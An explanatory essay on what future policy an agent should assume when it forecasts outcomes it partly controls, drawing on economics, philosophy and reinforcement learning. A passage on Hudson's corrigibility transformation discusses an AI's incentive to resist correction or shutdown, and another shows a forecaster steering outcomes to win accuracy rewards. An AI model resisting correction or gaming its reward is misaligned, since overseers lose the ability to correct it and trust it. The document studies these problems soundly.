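# Which future policy an agent should assume when predicting events it partly influences

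## Why a forecast of one's own future needs an assumed policy

In economics, decision theory and artificial intelligence, an *agent* is anything that chooses actions over time, such as a person, a central bank, a robot or a piece of software. Agents use forecasts to decide how to act, but many of the events they forecast depend partly on what they themselves will do later. For example, inflation next year depends on the interest rates that the central bank will set before then. A central bank's inflation forecast therefore includes an assumption about its own future behaviour, whether or not anyone states it. An agent might assume that it will carry on as it does now, do the best it can, or follow a fixed rule such as doing nothing. The choice of assumption affects the forecast and may affect the agent's decision. When engineers build a forecast into an AI system's goal, the assumption also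 affects what the system tries to bring about.

In *Prediction meets causal inference*, van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020) used the records of 2,045 Dutch patients who had begun dialysis to estimate the risk that a 50-year-old in that position dies within ten years. The risk is about 43% if doctors keep allocating kidney transplants as they did during the study, and 59–62%, depending on the estimation method, if nobody gets a transplant. Both figures answer the question "what is this patient's risk?", and neither is more correct, because they assume different transplant policies. Forecasters often don't state which policy they have assumed. Of sixteen published models of death on dialysis, five were published without an explanation of how transplants were handled, and van Geloven and colleagues concluded that the resulting risks can't be interpreted.

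### History, policy, event

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses the following definitions, slightly simplified here. An agent observes, acts, observes the result, and so on for at most *n* turns. A *history* $h$ is everything the agent has done and observed so far. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each possible next action after each possible history. A model of the world, $\mu$, gives the probability of each possible next observation after the agent acts.

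Neither $\mu$ nor $\pi$ fixes the future alone. The world model has a gap wherever the agent has to move, and the policy fills the gaps. With both in hand, one can take any complete history $h_n$ that begins with $h$ and multiply the probabilities along it, the agent's from $\pi$ and the world's from $\mu$. This gives $\mu(h_n \mid h, \pi)$, the probability that events take that course. An event $X$ then enters through an indicator $I_X$, which equals 1 on complete histories where $X$ happened and 0 where it did not (or something in between, if the record leaves doubt). The forecast is the sum

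$$P(X \mid h, \pi) = \sum_{h_n} I_X(h_n)\,\mu(h_n \mid h, \pi).$$

Without $\pi$, the histories have no weights to sum, so the probability of $X$ has no value until someone supplies a policy for the agent's remaining actions, called the *continuation policy*. The exception is an event whose probability no policy can change, such as the result of somebody else's coin toss. The sum is then the same for every $\pi$, so $\pi$ can be omitted. Armstrong and O'Rourke call any other event *riggable*, meaning that its probability depends on which policy the agent follows.

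They point out that an indicator is also a reward function, which gives a reward of 1 if $X$ happens and 0 if not. With another reward $R$ in its place, the same sum gives the expected total reward from $h$ onwards under $\pi$. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards, call this quantity the *value function*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses the common version for rewards that arrive at every step. This version still depends on $\pi$, but it multiplies a reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

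Methods for computing values are also methods for forecasting events, and researchers have used them that way for years. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) describes a robot that learns the answers to many predictive questions at once, each defined by a sensor signal, a policy and a time scale. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) gives the example of a taxi agent that predicts its probability of hitting a wall "when following a given policy". This probability is undefined unless a policy is specified.

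### A parcel, two roads and a junction

A driver stands at a depot with a parcel and wants to know whether it will arrive today. The back road gives a probability of 0.70, whatever the driver does later. The motorway leads to a junction. There the driver can pay a toll and take a tunnel, which gives 0.95, or take a bridge for nothing, which gives 0.40. If $q$ is the probability with which the driver's policy picks the tunnel, then

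$$P(X \mid \text{motorway}, \pi) = 0.95\,q + 0.40\,(1-q) = 0.40 + 0.55\,q.$$

Every number from 0.40 to 0.95 is the right forecast for some driver. The motorway is better than the back road when $q$ exceeds 6/11, or about 55%.

Suppose this driver actually pays the toll 30% of the time. The *on-policy assumption* is that the agent will keep behaving as it actually does, including its lapses and experiments. The forecast is then 0.565, so the driver should take the back road. The *optimal continuation* assumption is that the agent will always make the choice that best serves its present goal. Here the goal is to deliver the parcel today, and the tunnel serves it best. The forecast is then 0.95, so the driver should take the motorway.

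A *default policy* is a fixed policy chosen as a reference point, whether or not the agent will follow it. If the default is never to pay tolls, the motorway forecast is 0.40 and the back road looks better. The dialysis figure of 59–62% is a forecast under the default "no transplants", while the 43% is an on-policy forecast for the Dutch doctors.

A driver with no record of past trips might use a colleague's. The colleague takes the tunnel 80% of the time, so 84% of the colleague's motorway parcels arrived, and at 0.84 the motorway looks like the better route. The colleague's policy is the *behaviour policy*, which produced the data, and the driver's own is the *target policy*, whose results the driver wants to predict. Reweighting the colleague's trips to 30% tunnel and 70% bridge would bring the figure back to 0.565. A forecast rests on an *off-policy assumption* if it is made for any policy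 other than the one the agent is following, as the forecasts of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.84 are for this driver.

The *equilibrium assumption* requires a policy that the agent would still choose after predicting that it will follow that policy. The forecast therefore depends on what the driver will want at the junction. If prompt delivery will still matter more than the toll, the driver will take the tunnel, and the forecast is 0.95. If avoiding the toll will matter more once the booth is in sight, only the bridge meets the requirement, and the forecast is 0.40. A driver who leaves the depot planning to take the tunnel but will balk at the booth is *time-inconsistent*, meaning that they will not later want to carry out the plan they now prefer.

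| Assumption about the junction | Motorway forecast | Better road |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy (tunnel 30% of the time) | 0.565 | back road |
| Optimal continuation (tunnel) | 0.95 | motorway |
| Default policy (never pay tolls) | 0.40 | back road |
| Another driver's policy (tunnel 80% of the time) | 0.84 | motorway |
| Equilibrium, if the driver will still want the tunnel | 0.95 | motorway |
| Equilibrium, if the driver will by then prefer the bridge | 0.40 | back road |

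Forecasting gets harder when the forecast changes what the driver will want. Suppose the driver phones the customer before leaving. If the driver says "very probably today", the customer stays at home, and the driver pays the toll so as not to let the customer down. If the driver says "probably not", the customer goes out, and the driver sees no point in paying. Forecasts of 0.95 and 0.40 are therefore both correct once the driver has announced them. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such a forecast a fixed point, a prediction that still matches the forecaster's beliefs after the forecaster has made it.

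With a more contrary driver, there may be no fixed point. If good news makes the driver relax and take the bridge, while bad news makes the driver hurry through the tunnel, every forecast the driver hears will turn out wrong. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a similar example about Covid-19. Officials impose distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing prevents the cases, so no forecast is right. This happens because the officials switch abruptly from one response to the other. If the driver's chance of taking the tunnel fell smoothly as the forecast rose, some forecast in between would be correct. The paper's solution is to forecast many cases if officials do nothing and few if they act, which is true whatever the officials hear. It also proves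 that, if one knows only which things influence which, a conditional forecast is sure to have a correct value only when the condition blocks every path from forecast to outcome. For the contrary driver, the condition "if I take the motorway" is not enough, since the forecast can still affect the choice at the junction. The condition "if I take the motorway and then the tunnel" is enough because it fixes that choice too.

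### What a wrong assumption costs

A driver who assumes they will use the tunnel, but pays the toll only 30% of the time, takes the motorway expecting a 0.95 chance of delivering on time and gets 0.565. The back road would have given 0.70, so the mistake lowers the chance by 0.135, or 135 more late parcels per thousand. A second driver would pay the toll every time but wrongly assumes they will use the bridge, so they choose the back road at 0.70 and forgo 0.95, a loss of 0.25. This error is larger and harder to notice. Drivers who overestimate their willingness to pay find out at the toll booth, but a driver on the back road never reaches the junction and so gets no evidence about what would have happened there.

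The size of the forecast's error is a poor guide to the loss, because the choice depends only on which side of 0.70 the forecast falls. For the 30% driver, the no-tolls default makes the motorway forecast 0.165 too low but causes no loss, because the back road was the right choice anyway. The colleague's forecast of 0.84 is much nearer the truth than 0.95 is, but it causes the same loss.

### Accuracy, choice and motivation

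The customer deciding whether to stay in wants an accurate forecast, and the on-policy assumption is almost by definition the right one for accuracy. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), for example, an observer takes a trained agent whose policy no longer changes and estimates the probability that a given event occurs within a set number of steps.

A forecaster who can influence the outcome can improve its accuracy by making the outcome more predictable, even if that makes the outcome worse. Suppose the firm fines the driver by the squared gap between forecast and result, a standard way to reward honest probabilities. An honest forecast of $p$ then has an expected fine of $p(1-p)$: 0.21 on the back road, 0.24 over the bridge, and 0.0475 through the tunnel. If there is also a farm track by which parcels arrive 2% of the time, its expected fine is 0.0196,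 the lowest of all. A driver who cares only about the fine will take the farm track and correctly predict failure. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) therefore separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer the outcome. Such rewards also don't always secure honesty. For yes-or-no events, if the forecaster's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues show how to design scoring rules that bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that no rule can do this for events with more than two possible outcomes.

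To choose an act, an agent needs a separate forecast for each option. If the 30% driver takes each road half the time, the on-policy probability of delivery is 0.6325, which is accurate but doesn't help the driver pick a road. Van Geloven and colleagues make the same point about patients. The 43% already includes the transplants that doctors will probably perform, so a doctor cannot use it to decide whether to perform one, and a doctor who mistook it for the untreated risk would treat too few people. The same problem arises with the 4C mortality score, a widely used tool for hospital patients with Covid-19, which its makers recommended as a support for treatment decisions. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* repeats the objection that the score gives the risk of death only under the treatments already in use when it was built.

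The remedy is for the agent to stipulate only the act it is considering and to predict everything after that from what it will really do. For the driver, this means comparing 0.70 with 0.565. Some philosophers would object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates the dispute with a student who asks Professor Procrastinate for comments on a paper before a job talk. The best outcome is that the professor agrees and writes the comments. The worst is that the professor agrees but never writes them, which is what would happen if the professor agreed. *Actualists* hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, because what matters is what the professor would do. *Possibilists* hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action the professor could follow. A possibilist would tell the 30% driver to take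 the motorway. The actualist is right about which road delivers more parcels, but the possibilist has a case about obligation, because a driver who could pay the toll but won't is in a different position from one who finds the tunnel shut.

A more radical objection is that agents cannot rationally assign probabilities to their own choices while they are still deliberating about them. Hájek rejects the arguments for this thesis in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Even if the thesis is true, it poses only a limited problem here. At the depot, the driver is deliberating about the road and can still predict the toll decision by treating it as a later self's, unless the driver means to settle the whole trip at once.

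If an agent really will act optimally, the on-policy forecast and the optimal one are the same. Meulemans and colleagues describe two idealised AI agents that illustrate this. AIXI weighs every computable environment it might be in and plans as if all its later choices will be optimal. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from its past ones and uses that prediction to pick the best next action. Given enough time, Self-AIXI comes to behave like AIXI if its predictions of itself become accurate and certain other conditions hold. The two assumptions therefore give different forecasts because the agent is flawed or still has more to learn.

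A forecast can also serve to shape what an agent wants, and then a false assumption may be better. Suppose the firm pays the driver a bonus on leaving the depot, proportional to the forecast for the chosen road. If the firm bases the forecast on the driver's real habits, the driver gains by acquiring a toll pass and a reputation for using it. If the firm uses the no-tolls default, the forecast is 0.40 for the motorway and 0.70 for the back road, whatever the driver's habits are. The 0.40 is wrong as a prediction about this driver, but the bonus gives the driver no reason to change those habits.

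Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, applies this idea to AI systems that should be *corrigible*, meaning that they have no incentive to resist when people correct them, change them or shut them down through agreed channels. For each action, Hudson's agent receives the value it predicts on the assumption that it will refuse any change to its goal, plus a small bonus if it accepts. It therefore accepts, which makes the assumption false, and it has no reason to prevent a change because its reward never reflects one. Since the agent does not follow the assumed policy, nobody can check such a prediction by waiting to see what happens. Van Geloven and colleagues have the same problem with their estimate for patients who never get a transplant. The 59–62% figure holds only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the patients' survival, and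 more data from those records cannot confirm that they do.

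## Planners who foresee their own later choices, from 1955

People generally give less weight to a benefit or cost the later it comes, which economists call *discounting*. An economist who knows how someone discounts can work out the person's best plan for spending their savings over the coming years. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this plan usually fails to predict what the person will do, even if their tastes and means turn out exactly as expected.

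Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to spend between time 0 and time $T$. At time $\tau$, the consumer values a spending path $C(t)$ at

$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt,$$

where $u$ is the satisfaction that spending gives at time $t$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on it. The weight depends on $t-\tau$, the distance between that date and now. Strotz's example is drinking champagne next 26 September. If the date matters to him because it is his birthday, it matters as much in January as in August. If he discounts it because it is far off, its weight changes as September approaches.

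The best plan spreads the stock so that one more unit of spending would add the same weighted satisfaction at every date. But the weights depend on how far each date is from the present, so yesterday's best plan may not meet this condition today. Suppose someone has 100 units of food for three days, gets satisfaction equal to the logarithm of the amount eaten, and gives today a weight of 1 and each later day a weight of ½. On day 1, the best plan is to eat 50, 25 and 25. On day 2, the person has 50 units left, as planned, but day 2 now has twice the weight of day 3, so the person drops the plan and eats about 33 units that day, leaving 17 for day 3.

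Strotz proved that a consumer will always confirm earlier plans only if $\lambda(t)=k^t$ for some constant $k$, so that each further day of delay cuts the weight in the same proportion. Lattimore and Hutter extended the result in *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) to agents whose discounting changes with age. Such an agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses at any age are proportional to the weights it gave the same dates at the start. An agent that cares equally about every day up to a fixed date, and about nothing afterwards, is therefore time-consistent, but one that always cares about only the next ten days is not, because each morning it begins to care about a day it previously ignored.

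A *naive* planner doesn't foresee any of this. At every moment it picks the best plan by its present weights and assumes that it will carry the plan out (the optimal continuation assumption). In the food example, the naive planner expects to have 25 units on day 3 but has 17.

A *committed* planner makes the same forecast and then makes it true by removing the option to change course later or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz's examples include Christmas clubs, which lock up savings for low returns, and his own decision to receive his annual salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. He was more puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. He thought this was because they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities will arise, so they will also pay to keep their options open.

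A *sophisticated* planner can't bind itself but knows what its later selves will do. Strotz wrote that it looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow", which is the equilibrium assumption. With logarithmic satisfaction, the naive and sophisticated planners both eat 50, 33 and 17, but only the sophisticated one expects to. An observer therefore can't always tell from someone's behaviour what they assume about their own later choices. With other measures of satisfaction, foresight can lead a planner to save more or less than a naive one would.

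Strotz also gave a formula for the sophisticated plan, in which the planner behaves like someone who discounts at a constant rate equal to the true rate at the present instant. The formula is wrong in general because Strotz fixed how much the planner spends in each short interval and solved only for how to spread that spending within it, which leaves out the decision about how much to pass on to later selves. The usual method now is to work backwards from the end.

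### Games between selves

Strotz compared the consumer to a family of brothers. Each year the eldest divides the income from the family estate and then dies, and the next eldest, who weighs the brothers' interests differently, takes over. Economists have since modelled a time-inconsistent person as a series of players in a game who each make one move. *Backward induction* solves such a game by finding what the last player will do, then what the player before will do given that, and so on back to the first.

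Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which an agent can stop now for a reward of 4, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, its second self chooses between a reward of 3 at once and a reward of 1 followed by 3. The first self weights the three steps at 2, 1 and 2, so it values stopping at 8, continuing and then taking the 3 at once at 5, and continuing and then waiting at 9. A naive agent continues, expecting 9. But the second self weights the last two steps at 3 and 1, so it values taking the 3 at once at 9 and waiting at 6. The naive agent therefore ends up with 5 by the first self's weights, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and stops for 8.

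The solution is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a policy from which no self would want to depart after any history, given that the others will follow it. Lattimore and Hutter prove that their agents always have at least one, even with infinitely many selves, as long as very distant rewards count for little enough. There may be several, partly because a later self can be indifferent between two acts. Either act is then consistent with equilibrium, but an earlier self may care a great deal which one the later self chooses.

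Several equilibria can also arise when there is no last move to work back from. Suppose an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on, and cares only about the present step and the next. A naive agent always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects. A sophisticated agent should wait if its next self will collect, and collect if its next self will wait. This leaves two equilibria, each of which is a correct forecast if the agent assumes it. In one, the agent's policy is to collect at odd steps, so it gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, its policy is to collect at even steps, so it gets 2/3 at step 2.

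Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the better equilibrium by waiting, because it moves first. But the self at step 2 could then use the same argument to switch to the odd-step policy and wait for 3/4. If every self reasons this way, the agent again waits for ever. Lattimore and Hutter call the question of how the selves might settle on one equilibrium "surprisingly understudied", and take it as another reason to give agents time-consistent discounting. Others have since studied AI agents that ignore their own time-inconsistency and agents that take it into account.

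### A report, a ticket and four films

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, compared naive and sophisticated planners who must do something exactly once. Their planners give full weight to the present and the same reduced weight, $\beta$, to every later period. This weighting can explain why almost anybody asked in February would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but on 1 April most people would put the work off.

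In the first example, $\beta$ is ½ and the planner must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report, missing that week's film. The films get better each week, and the planner values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever week the planner chooses, so the planner only needs to compare the missed films.

In week 1, missing that week's film counts as a loss of 3, while missing next week's film counts as only 2.5. The naive planner therefore waits, sure they will write the report in week 2. But the comparison is 5 against 4 in week 2 and 8 against 6.5 in week 3, so they keep waiting and miss the best film, in week 4. The sophisticated planner works backward from the end and sees that they too would wait in week 3. Waiting in week 2 would therefore mean missing the week-4 film, which counts as a loss of 6.5, so they write the report in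 week 2 and lose only 5. Since they will write it then, they can safely see the film in week 1.

In the second example, the planner has a ticket for one of the same four films. The naive planner skips the first two, expecting to see the best one. In week 3, though, they choose the film worth 8, because the best film counts as only 6.5. The sophisticated planner foresees that choice. In week 2 they would compare 5 now with the 8 they would take in week 3, which counts as 4, and they would take the 5. In week 1 they therefore compare 3 now with that later 5, which counts as 2.5, and see the worst film of the four.

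| Planner | Report (cost) | Ticket (reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | week 4 (13) | week 3 (8) |
| Sophisticated | week 2 (5) | week 1 (3) |
| Committed in week 1 | week 2 (5) | week 4 (13) |
| Time-consistent ($\beta=1$) | week 1 (3) | week 4 (13) |

So a true forecast of one's own conduct can lead to a worse result than a false one. O'Donoghue and Rabin judge results from a long-run standpoint that counts every week equally, but the ticket example doesn't require a present-biased person to share it. Even the week-1 planner would prefer the naive planner's result, because a film worth 8 in week 3 counts as 4 in week 1, which is more than the 3 for the week-1 film.

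The sophisticated planner is right to take the 3 in week 1, given what they will do in week 2. They do worse than the naive planner because their later selves will also forecast correctly. If they were naive in week 1 only, they would wait and then take the 5 in week 2, which was worth 2.5 to them when they decided to wait. The naive planner's week-2 self is mistaken too, and so leaves the 5 alone.

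O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that a sophisticated planner never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences. When the cost is immediate and the reward comes later, the sophisticated planner always does at least as well. When the reward is immediate, neither type always does better, because acting early sometimes keeps the sophisticated planner from giving in to a later temptation with a large delayed cost.

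Foresight can also produce too much self-control. In another of their examples, a student can write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sport missed is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Saturday is best in the long run, with a net gain of 10. The naive student puts the work off until Sunday and nets 5. The sophisticated student foresees that waiting until Saturday would lead to another delay, so writes the paper on Friday and nets 9. An observer might conclude that this student was unusually patient.

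Even a slight bias toward the present can lead to large losses. Suppose a planner weights the future at 0.9 and has twenty weeks to do a task that takes 10 units of effort today and 10% more each week. The naive planner always prefers to wait until next week, since 0.9 × 11 is 9.9, and finally spends 67 units at the deadline. The sophisticated planner does the task at once for 10. If the 10 is instead a reward that grows by 10% a week, the sophisticated planner takes it at once, while the naive planner waits nineteen weeks and gets 61. These examples are consistent with Lattimore and Hutter's proof that an agent with nearly time-consistent discounting loses little by being naive, because their limit on the loss adds up the changes in weights from each self to the next, and twenty small changes can add up to a large one.

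Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, consider a naive planner who faces the same problem repeatedly. In each round, every self assumes that its later selves will act as they did in the round before. Hu and Zhou prove that if the planner starts with $T$ periods to go, this process turns the naive policy into the sophisticated one in at most $T-1$ rounds. In one of their cases, a gambler overweights small probabilities, which also causes time-inconsistency. This gambler needs two rounds, and the gambler's own valuation of the policy rises as the forecast improves.

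Their procedure gives a different result when applied to the films. The planner with the ticket gets 8 at first, 5 after one round and 3 after two. The planner with the report gives up 13, then 3, then 5, and so does best with a half-corrected forecast. After one round, this planner wrongly expects any delay to last until week 4, and so writes the report at once. In practice the learning might stop there. Under Hu and Zhou's procedure, each self learns what every later self would do, but a person who writes the report in week 1 never finds out what they would have done in week 2, just as the driver who always takes the back road never finds out what they would have done at the junction.

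O'Donoghue and Rabin think that real people are partly naive about their own later choices and partly able to foresee them. Smokers who enter a scheme that restricts their later choices must expect to be tempted, since a naive planner would see no reason to accept restrictions. Yet many people repeatedly fail to quit while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow.

### What Professor Procrastinate ought to do

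A sophisticated planner takes its later choices as given and plans around them. Actualists and possibilists disagree about whether this is acceptable when the later choice would be bad and the agent could avoid it. In the Professor Procrastinate case, a student asks for comments that the professor could write but never would. Actualists say she should decline the request, and possibilists say she should accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original version of the case comes from a 1978 essay by Holly Goldman, now Holly Smith. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in 1986.

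Possibilists, unlike naive planners, can predict that the professor will write nothing and still hold that she ought to accept. The two sides can agree about what she is able to do, because "able" has two senses. In the wide sense, she can accept and write the comments, because she can accept and will then be able to write. In the narrow sense, she can do both only if wanting or intending it now would be enough to get the comments written later. The two sides disagree about which sense determines the options that matter morally.

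The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. Suppose that the student will die if the professor accepts and then writes nothing. Possibilists must still hold that she ought to accept. They reply that she has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and a conditional obligation to decline if she won't write. The sensible advice to decline comes from the conditional obligation, which depends on the same forecast that actualists use.

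A friend who knows the professor well would surely tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but denies that it settles what she ought to do. If a contrary child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child turning right, we should not say "turn right", even though that is what the child ought to do. The analogy is imperfect because telling the child the truth would make the child turn left, while the professor could hear the whole truth about herself, agree with it, and decline for that reason.

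Christopher Woodard tests possibilism on a choice that affects only the person choosing. A nervous flyer could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, which would be best for her, but if she bought the ticket she would stay at home. Woodard finds it hard to believe that what she would do after buying the ticket is irrelevant to whether she should buy it. Michael Zimmerman replies that boarding the plane is under her control, so she ought to buy the ticket and board. His reply is consistent, but I suspect few people would advise her to buy the ticket.

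Actualism has an equally ugly implication. A murderer could kill nobody today or tomorrow. But if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow, and if he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, and that his own viciousness makes this right. Similarly, it implies that the professor escapes an obligation to help the student merely by being unreliable.

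Jackson and Pargetter soften this by tying each obligation to a set of options. The murderer ought to kill one person if we compare only what he can do today, but he ought to kill nobody if we compare what he can do over both days. He can't meet both obligations, but if he killed nobody on either day, the obligation to kill one would never have arisen. But they must then deny that someone who ought to accept and write ought to accept. Critics add that the theory doesn't settle which obligation should guide the agent's decision.

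Possibilism can excuse vice too. Travis Timmerman and Philip Swenson describe Apathetic Andy, who will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which bores him. He *could* play video games tonight and still give tomorrow. Since that course is among the best he could follow, possibilism permits him to play, even though he will then give nothing. Actualism, by contrast, requires Andy to do something about his character.

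Douglas Portmore's *securitism* takes a middle position. It counts a course of action as an option only if the agent can secure it now, meaning roughly that she would carry it out if she formed the right intention today, together with attitudes that it is reasonable for her to have. Portmore therefore doesn't require anyone to skip pizza if they could do so only by convincing themselves, against the evidence, that their life depends on it. In the professor's case, the verdict depends on whether a sincere decision today would be enough to make her write. If it would, and she would fail only because she would accept with no intention of writing, she ought to accept and write. If she would fail whatever she decided today, she ought to decline.

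This seems the right question for someone making a plan, but it doesn't remove the moral difficulty. Timmerman and others object that securitism still excuses the professor whose bad character is strong enough to defeat any resolution, and that it can still require terrible acts. Jacob Ross found a further problem with the case of Sally, whose character kidnappers will corrupt. No intention she can form today would stop her from killing someone in five years, although she will be able to refrain when the day comes. The most she can secure now is that she kills one person instead of two. Securitism therefore implies today that she ought to kill one person in five years, but when the day arrives it implies that she ought to kill no one. Ross's own version avoids this by asking what is best at each moment, taking as given only what the agent cannot control at that moment.

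Other philosophers have concluded that a single "ought" can't both guide an agent's choices and serve as the standard for criticizing her. Goldman distinguished a primary obligation from a secondary one that applies when the agent will not meet the first. Hybridists such as Timmerman and Yishai Cohen keep a possibilist standard for moral obligation and add a "practical ought" that takes the agent's failings into account. It can require her to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. I find this proposal the most convincing because the professor's choice of reply depends on what she will do, while our criticism of her depends on what she could have done. It does imply that a person can do what she practically ought to and still act wrongly.

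Nearly everyone in this debate assumes, for simplicity, that there is a fact about what the professor would freely do. *Probabilism* offers a solution for those who think freedom requires an open future, in which no such fact is settled in advance. One simple way to do without this fact is to use expected values. Suppose written comments are worth 10, declining is worth 4 and a broken promise is worth 0. If the professor would write the comments with probability $p$, accepting is worth $10p$, so she should accept when $p$ is above 0.4. The driver's choice between the motorway and the back road had the same form, with a threshold of 6/11.

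### Predicting a choice while making it

The professor can use such a calculation only if she can assign a probability to her own act. Some philosophers deny that anyone can sensibly do this while still deciding whether to act. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) defends a weak and a strong version of this thesis. The weak version is that people who are choosing must regard each option as something they might seriously do. The strong version is that they should not assign the options any probabilities, even middling ones. Wolfgang Spohn had argued for something close to the strong version in 1977.

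Levi's argument uses the idea that a person's degree of belief shows in the bets they would accept. Suppose that our driver has reached the junction, prefers the tunnel, and is offered a bet that pays £10 if they take the tunnel. The driver can choose either road and either accept or refuse the bet. At any price below £10, the best combination is to accept and take the tunnel, which guarantees a profit, so the fair price is £10. If fair prices measure belief, the driver is certain of taking the tunnel. But then, by the weak thesis, the bridge is no longer an option, and there is nothing left to decide. The same happens whenever one option is better than another, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi concludes that probabilities for one's present options are useless in deliberation and that standards of rational belief should prohibit them, though he doesn't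 claim that the result is contradictory.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) describes and then criticises a related argument that an agent's willingness to bet on their own act depends on the gain from the bet and how much they already value the act, not on the odds. Suppose the driver prefers the tunnel to the bridge by £3. If a bet on taking the bridge costs £5 and pays £10, the driver will buy it and take the bridge, because the net gain of £5 is more than £3. A bet that costs 50p and pays £1 has the same odds, but the driver will refuse it because a gain of 50p isn't worth giving up the tunnel.

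Rabinowicz replies, in a passage Levi quotes at length, that being willing to take the bet and the tunnel together doesn't imply being willing to take the bet alone. If the driver has any doubt about going through with the tunnel, paying £10 for a chance to win £10 back is a poor deal. Levi answers that a driver with such doubts doesn't fully control the choice, and so isn't deliberating in Levi's sense. James Joyce objects instead to the use of bets as a measurement. He argues that bets may be a bad guide to beliefs about one's own acts, but that it doesn't follow that there are no such beliefs. I think Joyce is right, because a bet on the tunnel gives the driver a new reason to take it, so the offer changes what it is meant to measure.

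Hájek, who rejects the main arguments for the thesis, also suggests several theoretical uses for such probabilities. Liu and Price defend the thesis on different grounds, which they call transparency. Roughly, people work out what they are about to choose by considering what to choose, not by looking for evidence about themselves. On this view, an observer can give the driver a 30% chance of taking the tunnel, but the driver at the junction can't adopt that figure and go on deciding. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what "degree of belief" means. Deciders plainly have degrees of belief about their own choices if any expectation counts as one, but Levi and Spohn have a better case if a degree of belief must be a guide to fair bets or come from evidence in the usual way.

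*Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) argues that Hájek overlooks both the best version of the thesis and a puzzle about how people deciding what to do should treat evidence about what they are likely to do. For example, a smoker who has failed to quit nine times may be deciding whether to try again. If they treat that record as settling the matter, deciding seems pointless, but if they ignore it, they plan as naively as the person who postpones the report every Saturday.

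The smoker can solve the problem in the same way as the driver at the depot, by deciding only whether to throw away the cigarettes tonight and using the record to predict whether they will buy more on Friday. Levi allows this because he accepts that people may assign probabilities to acts they don't currently control, so his thesis is compatible with sophisticated planning. The thesis is harder to apply to an agent who can't tell which decision they are facing, such as the absent-minded driver in a well-known puzzle, to whom the present and later choices look the same.

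## Which interest rate a central bank assumes in its own forecast, from 1976

A central bank has to predict its own later choices, as a person planning their savings does, but it also has to allow for a public that is trying to predict the bank. Many central banks aim to keep inflation near a target, such as 2% a year, mainly by setting a short-term interest rate. A higher rate discourages spending, which slows the rise in prices after a delay. The bank therefore acts on a forecast of inflation about two years ahead, which depends on the rates it will set in the meantime.

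Spending also depends on the interest rates people expect. Woodford (2005), in *Central-Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness*, points out that even a rise of a full percentage point would hardly affect spending if people thought it would last one night. The expected path of short-term rates over the coming months and years has a much larger effect, because it influences the cost of longer loans, share prices and exchange rates.

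### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s, economists routinely estimated equations from past data and used them to simulate new policies. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, summarised the method as

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the state of the economy, $x_t$ is whatever the government sets, $\varepsilon_t$ is chance, and $\theta$ is a set of numbers estimated from the data. To evaluate a policy, the economist inserted a sequence of future values for $x$. This works only if $\theta$ stays the same whichever sequence the government chooses. But $\theta$ describes how households and firms behave, which depends on what they expect the government to do. Economists call this objection the *Lucas critique*.

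In one of Lucas's examples, suppliers who see the price of their own product rise can't immediately tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They therefore produce more than normal when prices rise faster than they expected. Suppose that each point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent, and that inflation has averaged 2%. In years when it happened to reach 4%, output was 1% above normal, so higher inflation appears to raise output. If the government then aims for 4% every year, suppliers will come to expect 4%, and output will return to normal.

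The same act can have different effects under different policies. Lucas compared two tax credits for firms that buy equipment, one that firms expect to be permanent and one they expect to come and go. The temporary credit can raise investment about seven times as much, because firms buy while it lasts. If the credit is absent for five years on average and then available for one, it raises investment about 4.5 times as much as the permanent credit. Lucas offered these as rough figures and thought a more realistic account of how quickly firms adjust would reduce them.

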